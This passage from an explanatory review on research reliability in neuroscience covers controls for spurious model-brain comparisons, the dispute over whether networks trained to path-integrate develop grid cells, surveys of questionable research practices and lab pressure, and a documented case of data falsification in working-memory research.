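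| Tuning on the test data | Test once on data that nobody used for choosing | The score falls |
| A trivial feature doing the work | Score length, position, word rate and an untrained model | They do about as well |
| A similarity measure that is high for unrelated data | Use shuffled or random brain responses with the same number of dimensions | The score hardly changes |
| A language model filling in the answer | Remove the brain signal or replace it with noise | The output is almost as accurate |
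| A lucky seed | Report every run | The best run is far above the average |
| Unreliable labels | Trace them to their source and test on independently verified cases | Nobody can confirm them, or the model fails |

A shuffling control can mislead if it destroys the slow drift behind a result, as with the shuffled Bitcoin prices. In the EEG study, shuffling the labels image by image would have brought accuracy down to chance and made the result look sound. Shuffling them block by block would have labeled all 50 pictures of pandas "piano" and all 50 pictures of pianos something else. Accuracy would have stayed the same, showing that the program did not need the right labels.

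Labs can also test whether their scoring method would identify the right model if it were among the candidates. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes such a test with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out. The researchers fitted each model to the judgements, used it to generate artificial answers, and then compared how well all 20 models explained those answers. The model that generated the answers did not always fit them best. Brain scores depend on the same kind of flexible fitting, so a narrow win on a brain benchmark is weak evidence that the winning model is the most brain-like, even when the test data are clean.

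## Do networks trained to navigate develop grid cells?

A network can also resemble the brain because of choices its designers made before training. Several groups reported that networks trained to keep track of their position develop units resembling grid cells, a distinctive kind of neuron. Critics answered that the designers' settings, not the task, had produced the grids, and neuroscientists have argued about this since 2022. Nobody in the dispute has alleged misconduct. Both sides have published code, and they agree about much of what it does.

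### Cells that fire on a lattice

A grid cell fires whenever a rat exploring a room reaches one of many points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Researchers also call the pattern hexagonal, because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies input to the hippocampus. They come in groups called modules. Cells in one module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire in one or several places with no regular pattern.

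Many researchers think that grid cells support path integration, which means working out one's position from one's own movements. Someone who walks three metres forward in a dark room and then four metres to the left can work out that the door is five metres away. At each moment, the traveller updates an estimate:

new position = old position + velocity × time elapsed

Modellers could already build networks that tracked position with grid cells, but they had wired the networks by hand to produce the lattice. Those models showed how grid cells could track position, but not why a brain would use a lattice to do it. If a network trained only on the task developed a lattice, that would suggest that brains use one because it is a natural solution to path integration.

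### The claim that grids emerge from the task

In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained to navigate developed units resembling grid cells. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, trained a recurrent network, whose units feed activity back to one another, allowing it to hold a memory. The network received the velocities of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide and was trained to indicate the animal's position by activating the right simulated place cells. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 were significantly grid-like, and the proportion was similar when the team retrained the network 100 times. Edvard Moser, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, said the paper "came out of the blue, like a shot" (The Scientist, *Artificial Intelligence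 Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*).

The grids appeared only with regularisation, a family of techniques that constrain a network during training. The main technique was dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer's units at each time step. Banino and colleagues reported this but still concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

The network in Cueva and Wei's *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) output x and y coordinates instead. According to an update to DeepMind's announcement of its own study, the firing patterns in Cueva and Wei's network followed the shape of the room, with rectangular grids in a square room and triangular ones in a triangular room. A rat's grid cells typically keep their triangular lattice in both square and circular rooms.

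Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, who later defended the idea, were at first critics of these two studies. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), they reported that the units in DeepMind's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. They used a grid score, which is high when a map of a unit's activity looks the same after a 60-degree rotation. They then obtained much more regular triangular lattices by preventing the units' activity from going below zero, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and by giving each simulated place cell a "surround", a ring of inhibition around the spot where it was most active. They concluded that grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate "under simple biologically plausible constraints".

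### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test how often path integration produces grids. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose and training does not change. These included four types of network, four rules for turning a unit's input into activity, three training algorithms and several ways for the network to report its position. A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly grid-like if at least one of its units had a high grid score.

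Nearly 90 percent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 percent of those showed grid-like activity, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022).

The 10 percent figure depends on which settings the researchers included. They concentrated on settings close to those that had worked in earlier papers, which should have raised the figure, but they also included families of networks that never produced grids. The results for each kind of target (the output the network was trained to produce) are more informative.

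| Target | Did most networks learn to navigate? | Did grid-like units appear? |
|---|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | Yes | No |
| Distance and angle from a home point | Yes | No |
| Place cells, each with a simple bump of activity | Yes | No |
| Place cells, each with a bump and an inhibitory surround, all the same size | Yes | Sometimes, depending on the width and the random seed |
| The same, but with several bumps per cell and varied sizes | Yes | No |

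Real place cells are more like those in the last row. A single cell can respond to as many as 20 locations, according to the McGovern Institute, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real firing fields vary in size and have no inhibitory surround. When the team gave each simulated place cell an average of about four firing fields, with widths from 6 centimetres to 1 metre, the networks navigated just as accurately but developed no grid cells.

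Even with the favourable targets, the result depended on the width of the bump. In one online summary, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that 12 centimetres worked well, but that grid-like units appeared much less often at 11 or 13. In another, they made the stronger claim that such a change "eliminates" the grids.

Each network also nearly always developed a single module of grid cells, and so lacked the multiple modules that are a basic feature of the brain's grid system. The spacing of its lattice grew with the width of the bump that the researchers had chosen, so a model like this can't predict the spacing in a real brain.

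Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three earlier papers had described one formula for the place-cell targets while the code used another. The papers described a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a wide bell-shaped bump from a narrow one of equal height. The code rescaled each bump before subtracting, so that its values summed to one across all the place cells. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the formula as described, they got no grids. They could find the discrepancy because the original code was public.

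### How a target can contain a grid

The mathematical explanation comes largely from the theory of Sorscher and colleagues. Consider an idealised simulated place cell whose activity depends on the distance d from its preferred spot:

p(d) = exp(−d²/2σ²) − ¼ exp(−d²/8σ²)

The first term is a bump of width σ. The second is a lower bump twice as wide, and subtracting it creates the inhibitory surround. The factor of ¼ makes the positive and negative parts cancel when summed over the whole floor.

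Any pattern on a floor is a sum of waves, in the way that a chord is a sum of notes. For this place cell, the strength of the waves with spatial frequency k is proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

At k = 0, which means no variation across the floor, both terms equal 1 and cancel. At very high frequencies both are close to zero. The strongest waves lie in between, with a wavelength of about 6.5σ. If σ is 12 centimetres, the wavelength is about 78 centimetres, and doubling σ doubles the wavelength.

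A network that has to produce many such place cells from a limited set of units does best when the activity of those units follows the strongest waves. The waves can run in any direction, so many combinations are equally good. If activity cannot be negative, the best combination is three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice. Without the surround, only the first term remains. It is largest at k = 0, so the dominant pattern is uniform activity.

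This calculation does not use velocity. Sorscher and colleagues themselves got triangular lattices with the same kind of place cells in a simpler network that does no path integration. They accept that the existence of grid cells would not by itself imply that the cells' task is path integration.

### The reply and the rejoinder

In November 2022, the defenders replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues). They argued that the critics' results were "entirely consistent" with the existing theory, because grids appear robustly when the theory predicts them and do not appear when it doesn't. A year later, the critics' rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), described the reply's arguments and tested several of them.

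One disagreement was about the width of the bumps. In their reply, the defenders had shown grids at widths from 11 to 13 centimetres and called the result robust. The critics responded that their own tests had covered a wider range, from 8 to 20 centimetres. They repeated their experiment with 4,096 units per network instead of 1,024, to match the defenders' settings, and again found the grids highly sensitive to width. This does not fully settle the matter. If grids are reliable from 11 to 13 centimetres, the critics' early summaries were too strong, but such a narrow range would still be weak evidence that the result is generic.

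The two sides also disagreed about whether lattices emerge when the target place cells have a simple bump and no surround, a shape that would be easier to justify biologically. The defenders released code that produced lattices from such targets, though the lattices were square. The critics ran it and found that the lattices disappeared when they reduced the dropout, while the network still navigated well. They then trained the defenders' earlier type of network on bumps from 5 to 50 centimetres wide, and the results were no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

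Another group's work supports the critics on this point. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained several types of network and found that triangular lattices depended on an extra constraint, which makes a step of a given length change the network's activity by the same amount in every direction. The group included Xue-Xin Wei, who co-wrote one of the two original papers in 2018.

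The critics also argued that the theory does not reliably predict what happens in training. In their 2022 experiments, they had trained 1,086 networks using a more general difference of Gaussians, with settings for which the theory allowed grids. Only one did at least as well as networks trained on the targets in the defenders' code. Two more networks with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly.

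### Facts, words and explanations

Both sides accept that a network can learn path integration without developing grids, and that the shape of the targets largely determines whether it develops them. They disagree mostly about what these results mean, but also about how precise the settings must be and how well the theory describes trained networks.

Part of the dispute concerns the word "emerge". The defenders use it because the network develops the lattice under certain constraints, without anyone wiring it in. The critics object to saying that grids emerge from path integration when they appear only if researchers choose targets that favour them, and those targets don't improve navigation. In their rejoinder, the critics said their complaint was never that the networks needed tuning.

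The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. A reader told that grids emerge in a "generic network trained to path integrate" would expect most such networks to develop them, but most do not. Schaeffer and colleagues also complained that the highlights and summary of the defenders' 2023 article left out the special targets. They are right that the highlights mention only nonnegative firing, although a short description beside them calls "center-surround outputs" essential.

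The more important question is whether these networks explain the brain's grid cells. To say they do is a claim about mechanism on the ladder of claims. The theory explains the lattice only if something in the brain does the job of the special targets. Sorscher and colleagues say that their place cells are a way to explore possible networks, not a model of how grid cells develop, and that any stable spatial signals with the same correlations would work. That makes the theory more flexible, but someone still has to find those signals. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), the critics tested a related assumption, that the overlap between place cells' activity at two points depends only on the distance and direction between them. They checked it against 320 recording sessions and judged it unlikely to hold in real brains.

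A network's success at predicting recorded brain activity does little to answer this question. Sorscher and colleagues found that their trained network predicted the activity of cells in the rat entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other rats did. But random patterns with the same average and correlations as the recordings also predicted it almost as well.

### Where the question stands in 2026

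*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 review by Dorrell and Whittington in the journal *eLife*, offers a partial reconciliation. Networks that only encode position efficiently can produce triangular lattices, but some of the lattices are rotated by 30 degrees relative to others. Real modules contain shifted copies of a single lattice, and models reproduce this when they also have to path-integrate. To produce several modules, the models must also be rewarded for separating positions that they still confuse. On this account, path integration is an important part of the explanation for grid cells, but it doesn't produce them alone. Dorrell and Whittington are not neutral judges, because they have developed models of this kind themselves.

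In comments published by *eLife*, a referee raised a form of the critics' objection. The referee wrote that researchers use models like those of Sorscher and colleagues to find out both what grid cells do and which settings produce them, which lets researchers adjust the settings until the task they favour gives the right answer. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they "never found this as damning as Schaeffer et al. argued". They think a theory that works only for certain settings is correct only within that range, but can still be useful.

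That is a fair answer to the complaint about sensitivity, since a brain could have very specific settings. But the theory's supporters still need evidence that the brain's settings are in the right range, and so far there is none for place cells with inhibitory surrounds.

All three referees also thought the review overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration. Path integration is hard to test in rodents separately from other ways of navigating, and grid patterns become less regular in large or three-dimensional spaces. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down their account, though they still think the evidence as a whole points to path integration.

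### Predicting a finding or fitting a known one

Everyone who trained these networks already knew what grid cells looked like. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who took no part in the 2022 study, told the McGovern Institute that such "postdiction" is less powerful than prediction. Networks have many adjustable settings, so it is not very surprising that some reproduce a known result.

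The number of settings a lab tried therefore matters. If one setting in ten produces grids, a lab trying settings at random has an 88 percent chance of finding one that works within 20 attempts. If the lab then reports only that setting, readers will think the result far more typical than it is. Sorscher and colleagues had a theory to guide them and did not need to search blindly, but without a full sweep in a paper, readers can't tell how the lab chose its settings. Dorrell and Whittington, who are more sympathetic to these models than the critics, also recommend that modellers run such sweeps and explain how the results limit their claims.

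A reader can also look for assumptions that already contain the answer, for example by changing something the task does not require. When the critics replaced the special place-cell targets with coordinates, the networks still navigated but the grids disappeared, which shows that the grids depended on the choice of targets.

A modelling method that could have fitted several different findings gains little support from fitting the real one. In the simulations by Sorscher and colleagues, wide place cells without surrounds gave square grids, and adding surrounds gave irregular ones. Triangular lattices appeared when the researchers also ruled out negative activity. If neuroscientists had discovered square grid cells in 2005, a modeller could have chosen settings to match those.

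The older hand-wired models have a better record of prediction, even though their designers built in the lattice. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, these models predicted that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same across different environments and states such as sleep, and experiments later confirmed this. Fiete, one of the critics, co-wrote one of the best-known hand-wired models, so the critics also have a theory to defend, but it is on record that the predictions came before the experiments.

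The trained networks may have one modest success of this kind. One of the *eLife* referees pointed to a 2025 study that found small differences in spacing and orientation between grid cells in the same module. The network that Sorscher and colleagues had published earlier shows loosely similar variation. Nobody had chosen its settings to reproduce that finding, so even a loose match is better evidence than the lattice itself.

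Newer models need fewer convenient assumptions. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network with no hand-designed place cells. It learns to predict what an animal will sense next from its movements and distorted earlier sensations, and it develops both grid cells and place cells. It also reproduces several experimental findings, including how the cells respond when a wall is removed and that place cells appear before grid cells in young animals. Matching several findings with one network is harder than matching one, but experimenters had already reported all of them. A stronger test would be to publish a prediction about an experiment that nobody has done yet.

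## How common are questionable practices, and how strong is the pressure to overstate?

Published articles can't show how often modellers leave out failed attempts, because a modeller who tries forty settings may report only the one that works. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous surveys, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In a meta-analysis of 42 studies cited by Nagy and colleagues, about 12.5 percent of researchers had used at least one questionable practice, compared with 94 percent in the best-known single survey.

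Part of the gap arises because the surveys count different practices. Nagy and colleagues catalogued 40, from planning a study to publishing it, in quantitative research only. Other lists add habits that waste time or misplace credit without changing a result, such as listing an author who did not contribute.

### What psychologists admitted

*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) reports a survey emailed to 5,964 psychologists at major US universities, which asked whether they had ever used any of ten practices. Of the psychologists contacted, 2,155 (36 percent) responded, though a third of those did not finish. To encourage honesty, the researchers told one group of respondents that they would donate more to a charity of the respondent's choice if a scoring formula rated the answers as truthful.

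| Practice | Admitted, no incentive | Admitted, with incentive | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 55.9% | 58.0% | 72% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 62% |
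| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

The combined estimate is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of three numbers: the admission rate, the respondents' guess at what share of psychologists had used the practice, and the admission rate divided by their guess at what share of those who had used it would admit it. If 35 percent admit to a practice and respondents think that only half of those who used it would say so, the third number is 70 percent.

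Two of the three numbers therefore depend on guesses about colleagues, and for falsification the combined estimate is five times the admission rate. Bell and Kampman confused these two measures when they proposed a similar survey for machine learning. They wrote that 67 percent of the psychologists admitted selective reporting and 54 percent admitted HARKing (presenting an unexpected finding as predicted), but those are the combined estimates. The highest admission rates were 50 and 35 percent.

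Respondents who admitted to a practice usually thought they had been right to use it. In a follow-up survey, John and colleagues asked about the same practices in general, and the ratings were much less favourable.

Surveys in another country and another field found similar admission rates. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) repeated the American survey in Italy, where 88 percent of respondents admitted at least one practice. In *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* (Fraser, Parker and colleagues, 2018), 64 percent of 807 researchers said they had at least once left out results because they were not significant, and 51 percent said they had presented an unexpected finding as predicted.

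### "Ever" is not "often"

In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) made the main criticism of the American survey, arguing that several questions were so loosely worded that honest researchers had to say yes. For example, a careful researcher who runs dozens of extra checks cannot report every measure, and most of the omissions may be harmless. They also argued that nobody can truthfully deny having looked at results before deciding whether to collect more data. That example is less convincing, because adding data until a result becomes significant produces extra false positives unless the analysis corrects for it.

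Their more serious objection was that the survey counted people who had ever used a practice and called this its prevalence. They compared this to estimating church attendance from the share of people who have ever entered a church.

Fiedler and Schwarz then surveyed 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association, about 35 percent of its membership. They tightened most of the questions and asked anyone who said yes how many of their published findings the practice had affected. Forty-seven percent of respondents had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but only about 10 percent of findings overall were affected. Twenty-two percent had rounded down p-values, which affected 3.9 percent of findings. Across the ten practices, the share of people who had used a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected.

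A smaller survey by John and colleagues suggests that yes-or-no questions can also miss occasional use. They asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could only answer yes or no admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Of the second group's admissions, 64 percent were "once or twice" and only 10 percent were "frequently".

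*Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to separate the share of researchers who admit a questionable practice from the share of publications it affects. It surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark (a 22 percent response rate) and 1,307 in four other countries (4 percent). Each person saw nine practices from a list of 25 and said how many of their recent publications involved each one. About nine in ten admitted at least one practice. In Denmark, 47 percent of those asked admitted HARKing in quantitative work, 45 percent overselling results and 38 percent p-hacking. But on average, the estimated share of publications affected by a practice was about a third of the share of researchers who admitted it.

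Even so, questionable practices could affect many findings, because their small individual rates add up, as false positives do across ten tests. The practices probably overlap, since John and colleagues found that people who admitted to the rarer ones usually admitted to the common ones too. That overlap would lower the total.

None of these numbers can be converted into a share of false findings. For example, a lab that drops a redundant measure would answer the first question in the American survey the same way as a lab that drops a measure that contradicts its hypothesis. Brooker (2026), in *An empirical investigation into the social, psychological, and structural correlates*, describes a well-known simulation in which four flexible analysis choices raised the false positive rate to as much as 61 percent. But Brooker also lists work arguing that questionable practices explain less of the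 replication crisis than many people assume.

### How many researchers make up data?

The largest of these surveys is Dutch and is reported in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022). The team invited researchers in every field, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. The response rate was 21 percent at the eight institutions that supported the survey, but they could not calculate it reliably for the other fourteen.

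About 51 percent said they had frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices in the previous three years. "Frequently" meant a score of at least 5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), which is a stricter test than asking whether they had ever done so. Two of the most common practices make results look stronger: not submitting valid negative studies (17.5 percent) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17 percent). The 51 percent also includes people who supervised junior colleagues poorly or kept inadequate notes, which doesn't make results look stronger.

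The survey also produced unusually high estimates of misconduct. It put fabrication at 4.3 percent and falsification at 4.2 percent, and estimated that 8.3 percent of researchers had done at least one of them in three years. By comparison, *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* describes a meta-analysis of 18 earlier surveys in which about 2 percent of researchers admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once.

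The Dutch team used randomised response, a technique that protects people who confess. In one common version, each person secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can tell what an individual's "yes" means, but if p is the true rate of fabrication, then

share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6)p

If p is 4.3 percent, about 19.5 percent of people will say yes, compared with 16.7 percent if nobody has fabricated anything.

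People have less reason to lie under this system, so the higher Dutch figures may be closer to the truth. But the estimate depends on a small difference, so careless answers can distort it. Suppose nobody had fabricated data, but 5 percent of respondents ignored the die and picked an answer at random. With this version of the design, the formula would still give a fabrication rate of 2.5 percent. The error depends on the exact design, and the published margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way may not cover it.

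Asking about colleagues gives higher numbers still. In the meta-analysis of 18 surveys, about 14 percent of respondents personally knew a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or modified data. A whole department can know about one notorious case, so this figure doesn't measure how many researchers had done it.

Because response rates were low, all these figures could be too low or too high. People with something to hide may avoid a survey about integrity, while people angry about misconduct may be especially keen to answer.

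### What about neuroscience and machine learning?

*Questionable science and reproducibility in electrical brain stimulation research* (Héroux, Loo and colleagues, 2017) is the closest thing to a survey of neuroscientists, though it covers only researchers who stimulate the brain through the scalp. Of the 976 researchers invited, 154 (16 percent) completed the survey. A quarter of respondents admitted adjusting a statistical analysis to optimise the results, and 43 percent knew of others who had. Fourteen percent admitted selectively reporting outcomes, and 41 percent knew of others who had.

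The team also checked 100 randomly chosen articles from the field. Only two disclosed any of the practices in the survey, although 92 percent of respondents thought articles should disclose them. Ninety of the articles reported a positive main finding, but only about half of the respondents who used the two most common techniques could routinely reproduce published effects.

An earlier survey of magnetic stimulation, *The Use and Abuse of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation to Modulate Corticospinal Excitability* (Héroux, Taylor and Gandevia, 2015), received responses from only 47 of the 153 people invited. According to the corrected figures (2016), 38 percent of respondents had screened for participants who responded to the stimulation, and 81 percent knew of others who had. Such screening can make a treatment appear to work on people in general when it works only on some.

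In the survey by John and colleagues, psychologists working in neuroscience admitted to an average of 35 percent of the ten practices and those who did modelling to 33 percent, compared with 40 percent in social psychology and 27 percent in clinical psychology. But the questions were about practices such as rounding p-values, so the answers are weak evidence about how someone builds a simulation.

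None of these surveys gives separate rates for computational neuroscientists, including rates of fabrication or pressure from supervisors. They also do not show how many modellers try dozens of settings and report one, choose the best random seed, tune a decoder on its test data, or tune a rival model less than their own. Bell and Kampman wrote in 2021 that researchers could easily run a survey like John and colleagues' in machine learning, but it is unclear whether anyone has.

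Applying a rate from psychology to computational neuroscience would be risky, because fields disagree about what is questionable. Nagy and colleagues describe focus groups in which 105 researchers from five broad areas of scholarship came up with 40 questionable practices. Only one arose repeatedly in all five areas, and 19 came from a single area.

### Pressure from a supervisor

The most direct evidence of pressure inside labs comes from cancer research. Mobley, Linder and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Data Reproducibility in Cancer Research*, questioned staff at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, including graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Of the trainees who answered each question:

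- 31.4 percent (44 of 140) had felt pressure from a mentor to prove a hypothesis even though their data might not support it.
- 18.6 percent (27 of 145) had come under pressure to publish findings that they doubted.
- 48.9 percent (68 of 139) knew of mentors who required a high-impact publication before a trainee could leave the lab.

Only 171 of the 1,159 trainees responded, and those who had bad experiences may have been more likely to do so. If no other trainee had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis, the 44 who reported it would be about 4 percent of all the trainees. The true figure could be anywhere from about 4 percent to well above 31 percent, and it applies to one institution in 2012.

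The survey also can't show how often mentors were wrong to pressure their trainees. A trainee's experiment may fail because of a technical mistake, and a good supervisor will sometimes insist on repeating it. Pressure to publish a result that the trainee doubts is harder to excuse, although the supervisor may have good reasons to trust it.

Some trainees had a lot to lose by refusing. Mobley and colleagues report comments from foreign researchers whose visas, and so their families' right to stay in the country, depended on their jobs. Trainees were also less likely than senior faculty to publish results that contradicted a published finding. Among respondents who had failed to reproduce a finding and said what they did next, 18 percent of trainees had published their results, compared with 48 percent of senior faculty.

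Younger scientists reported more pressure in a broader survey too. *The culture of scientific research* (2015) reports that 33 percent of respondents under 35 had felt tempted or under pressure to compromise on research integrity and standards, compared with 21 percent of older respondents. Respondents were not asked whether they had given in.

### How incentives could lead a lab to overstate

Smith (2022), in *What's Right and Wrong in Preclinical Science*, describes these incentives as a neuroscientist who runs a mouse lab. Scientists need publications to obtain grants, promotion and invitations, and a study that finds nothing helps them very little. Properly testing a small effect may take far more animals than a new lab can afford. Grant reviewers want preliminary results that fit the hypothesis, and journal reviewers want a clean story. When a trainee's mistake spoils months of work,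 the head of the lab must choose between abandoning the study and rescuing the data "in less-than-perfect ways".

Computational labs face some pressures that Smith does not discuss. Machine learning labs often publish at conferences, and a lab that misses a deadline may wait months for another, so it may submit without rerunning its model with more seeds or tuning the baseline properly. Benchmark rankings reward the highest score, even when the lead is no bigger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

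These explanations are plausible, but researchers have measured only some of the links.

| Pressure | How it could lead to overstatement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to publish | Labs choose analyses that give publishable results | Measured: a modest link with questionable practices, but no clear link with fabrication or falsification |
| Journals' preference for positive results | Labs drop or reinterpret null results | Partly measured: unpublished studies and a very high share of positive articles, but not how much of this journals cause |
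| Dependence on grants | Labs need strong results for the next application | Measured in the Dutch survey: no clear separate link |
| Short contracts and visas | Junior researchers can't afford a failed project or a dispute | Reported by trainees, but the effect on results is unmeasured in these surveys |
| Conference deadlines | Labs skip checks to submit on time | Plausible only |
| Benchmark rankings | Labs tune until they win and report the best run | Plausible only |

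The best measurements of publication pressure come from the Dutch and Danish surveys. Dutch researchers who felt one standard deviation more publication pressure had 22 percent higher odds of frequently using a questionable practice, equivalent to a chance of about 55 percent instead of 50. Their odds of fabrication or falsification were an estimated 9 percent higher, but the uncertainty ranged from 25 percent lower to 59 percent higher, so the Dutch survey can't show whether publication pressure leads to misconduct.

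In Denmark, a similar increase in perceived pressure raised the estimated share of affected publications by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points, from averages of about 11 to 14 percent. A local research culture that paid more attention to quality and integrity lowered the share by roughly the same amount.

These are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. People who have used questionable practices may remember more pressure because it helps to excuse them, and Schneider and colleagues point out that blaming the system is convenient for researchers. The statistics could also understate the harm done by a shortage of grants. If the shortage makes people feel more pressure to publish, comparing only people who feel equal pressure would hide part of that harm.

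*Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* reports a survey in which 62 percent of 1,630 participants said that pressure to publish "always" or "very often" contributes to irreproducible results. The response rate was 7 percent. The survey is good evidence of what its participants believe, but it doesn't measure how much pressure to publish affects reproducibility.

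Incentives can also spread loose methods without anyone feeling pressured. Some labs may sincerely believe in loose methods that produce exciting results quickly. If those labs win more grants and train more students, their methods will spread. Héroux and colleagues describe this as a form of natural selection, and surveys of how much pressure researchers feel would miss it.

### A complaint from inside systems neuroscience

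*Problems in Neuroscience* (Lin, 2026), a guest post published in the Good Science Project's newsletter in December 2026, gives a similar account. Lin complains that an "alarming proportion" of the papers in top journals on systems neuroscience, the study of how networks of neurons produce behaviour, are essentially worthless. Lin blames weak data made to look rigorous by elaborate statistical or computational analysis, and says that real fraud is not that common. Lin also claims that careful scientists lose funding because they seem unproductive, and that criticising members of powerful academic "families" can damage a career.

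The newsletter presents the post's author as Henry Lin, a professor at Duke University, but a commenter asked whether the real author was another neuroscientist with a nearly identical name. The post names no papers and gives no numbers, so readers cannot check its examples or its claim that the problem is getting worse. The newsletter's editor, Stuart Buck, conceded that the post would be more compelling if it named names, and said people fear the consequences of criticising a leading colleague.

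That fear reasonably explains the lack of names, and it also means that public silence about a lab is weak evidence that colleagues trust its work. But in a field with thousands of researchers, some would probably make complaints like this whether 5 percent or 50 percent of its prominent papers were worthless, so the post can't replace better measurements, though it is a reason to look for them.

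## How does falsification come to light, and how does it differ from honest error?

Anonymous surveys give rough estimates of how many researchers falsify data, but they don't show how falsification comes to light. Four cases from neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour have an unusually full public record. Official bodies found misconduct in the first two. In the third, critics and authors still disagree about what went wrong, and in the fourth, nobody has alleged anything worse than a mistake. The cases are not a representative sample of falsification, because undetected falsification leaves no public record.

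### Outliers that did not fit the prediction

In July 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity announced that David Anderson, a graduate student at the University of Oregon, had falsified data in four papers on visual working memory, the ability to hold in mind what one has just seen. According to the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), Anderson knowingly removed outliers or replaced them with average values to make the results match predictions. The falsified results appeared in 11 figures or parts of figures. Anderson admitted the misconduct and agreed to three years of supervision in federally funded health research.

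Anderson's supervisor, Edward Awh, said in Retraction Watch's *Oregon grad student admits to faking data in four neuroscience papers* (2015) that he learned of potential problems from Anderson himself and alerted the university within hours. Neither of them publicly explained what prompted Anderson's disclosure.

In experiments of this kind, a person briefly sees several items and then reproduces the colour or angle of one of them from memory. Some answers are guesses and others are roughly right, so researchers often fit a mixture of two curves to the errors:

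probability of an error = (1 − g) × bell-shaped curve + g × flat line

Here g is the share of guesses, and the width of the bell shows how imprecise the memories are. Anderson and colleagues claimed that memories become less precise as the number of items grows, but only up to a limit that differs from person to person. To test this, a researcher can fit the curves for each person at each number of items, find the number at which the bell stops widening, and check whether it correlates with how many items the person can remember.

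A plot of that correlation has one dot per person, and each dot summarises many answers through two rounds of fitting. If someone edits the answers before the first round or the widths before the second, the plot will look normal.

In 2013 two outsiders, Ronald van den Berg and a colleague, reanalysed the group's data because they found its conclusion implausible. They noticed that one correlation was much stronger than either of the models they tested would predict. They also found that the group's fitting program often settled on a poor solution, and fixing this lowered R², the share of variation explained, from about 0.65 to 0.55. Because they had found a real fault, they put the rest down to chance and "never thought of fraud". The colleague described the episode in a comment on Retraction Watch's article.

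In a small sample, editing two people's data can create a finding. Suppose 12 people show a correlation of 0.60 between two measures (p is about 0.04). Two others contradict the pattern. One is two standard deviations above average on the first measure and 1.5 below on the second, and the other is the reverse. With all 14 people, the correlation is close to zero. Leaving out the two brings it back to 0.60, but a careful reader could count the dots on the plot and notice that two people are missing. Replacing both people's values with averages also gives 0.60, and because the sample still appears to contain 14 people, p falls to about 0.02.

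Anderson's co-authors later found omissions in two papers that the ORI's finding did not cover. Awh (2016), in *Awh Statement for Retraction Watch*, reported that data points were missing from a correlation in one of them, contrary to the paper's methods section and statistics. In the other, a brain-imaging study, the main pattern held up in a completely new analysis of the raw data, but 2 of the 14 participants were missing from a correlation between brain activity and performance. The correlation disappeared when the co-authors put them back.

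All the authors, including Anderson, asked to retract both papers and two more in which they no longer had confidence. According to Retraction Watch's *More retractions bring total to 7 for neuroscience pair, 2 more pending*, this would bring Awh and Anderson's total to nine retractions. One of the nine was an earlier paper with an error in its analysis code, which Awh said was unrelated to the misconduct. The total therefore includes cases of falsification, an honest mistake, and papers in which nobody had publicly identified a specific fault.

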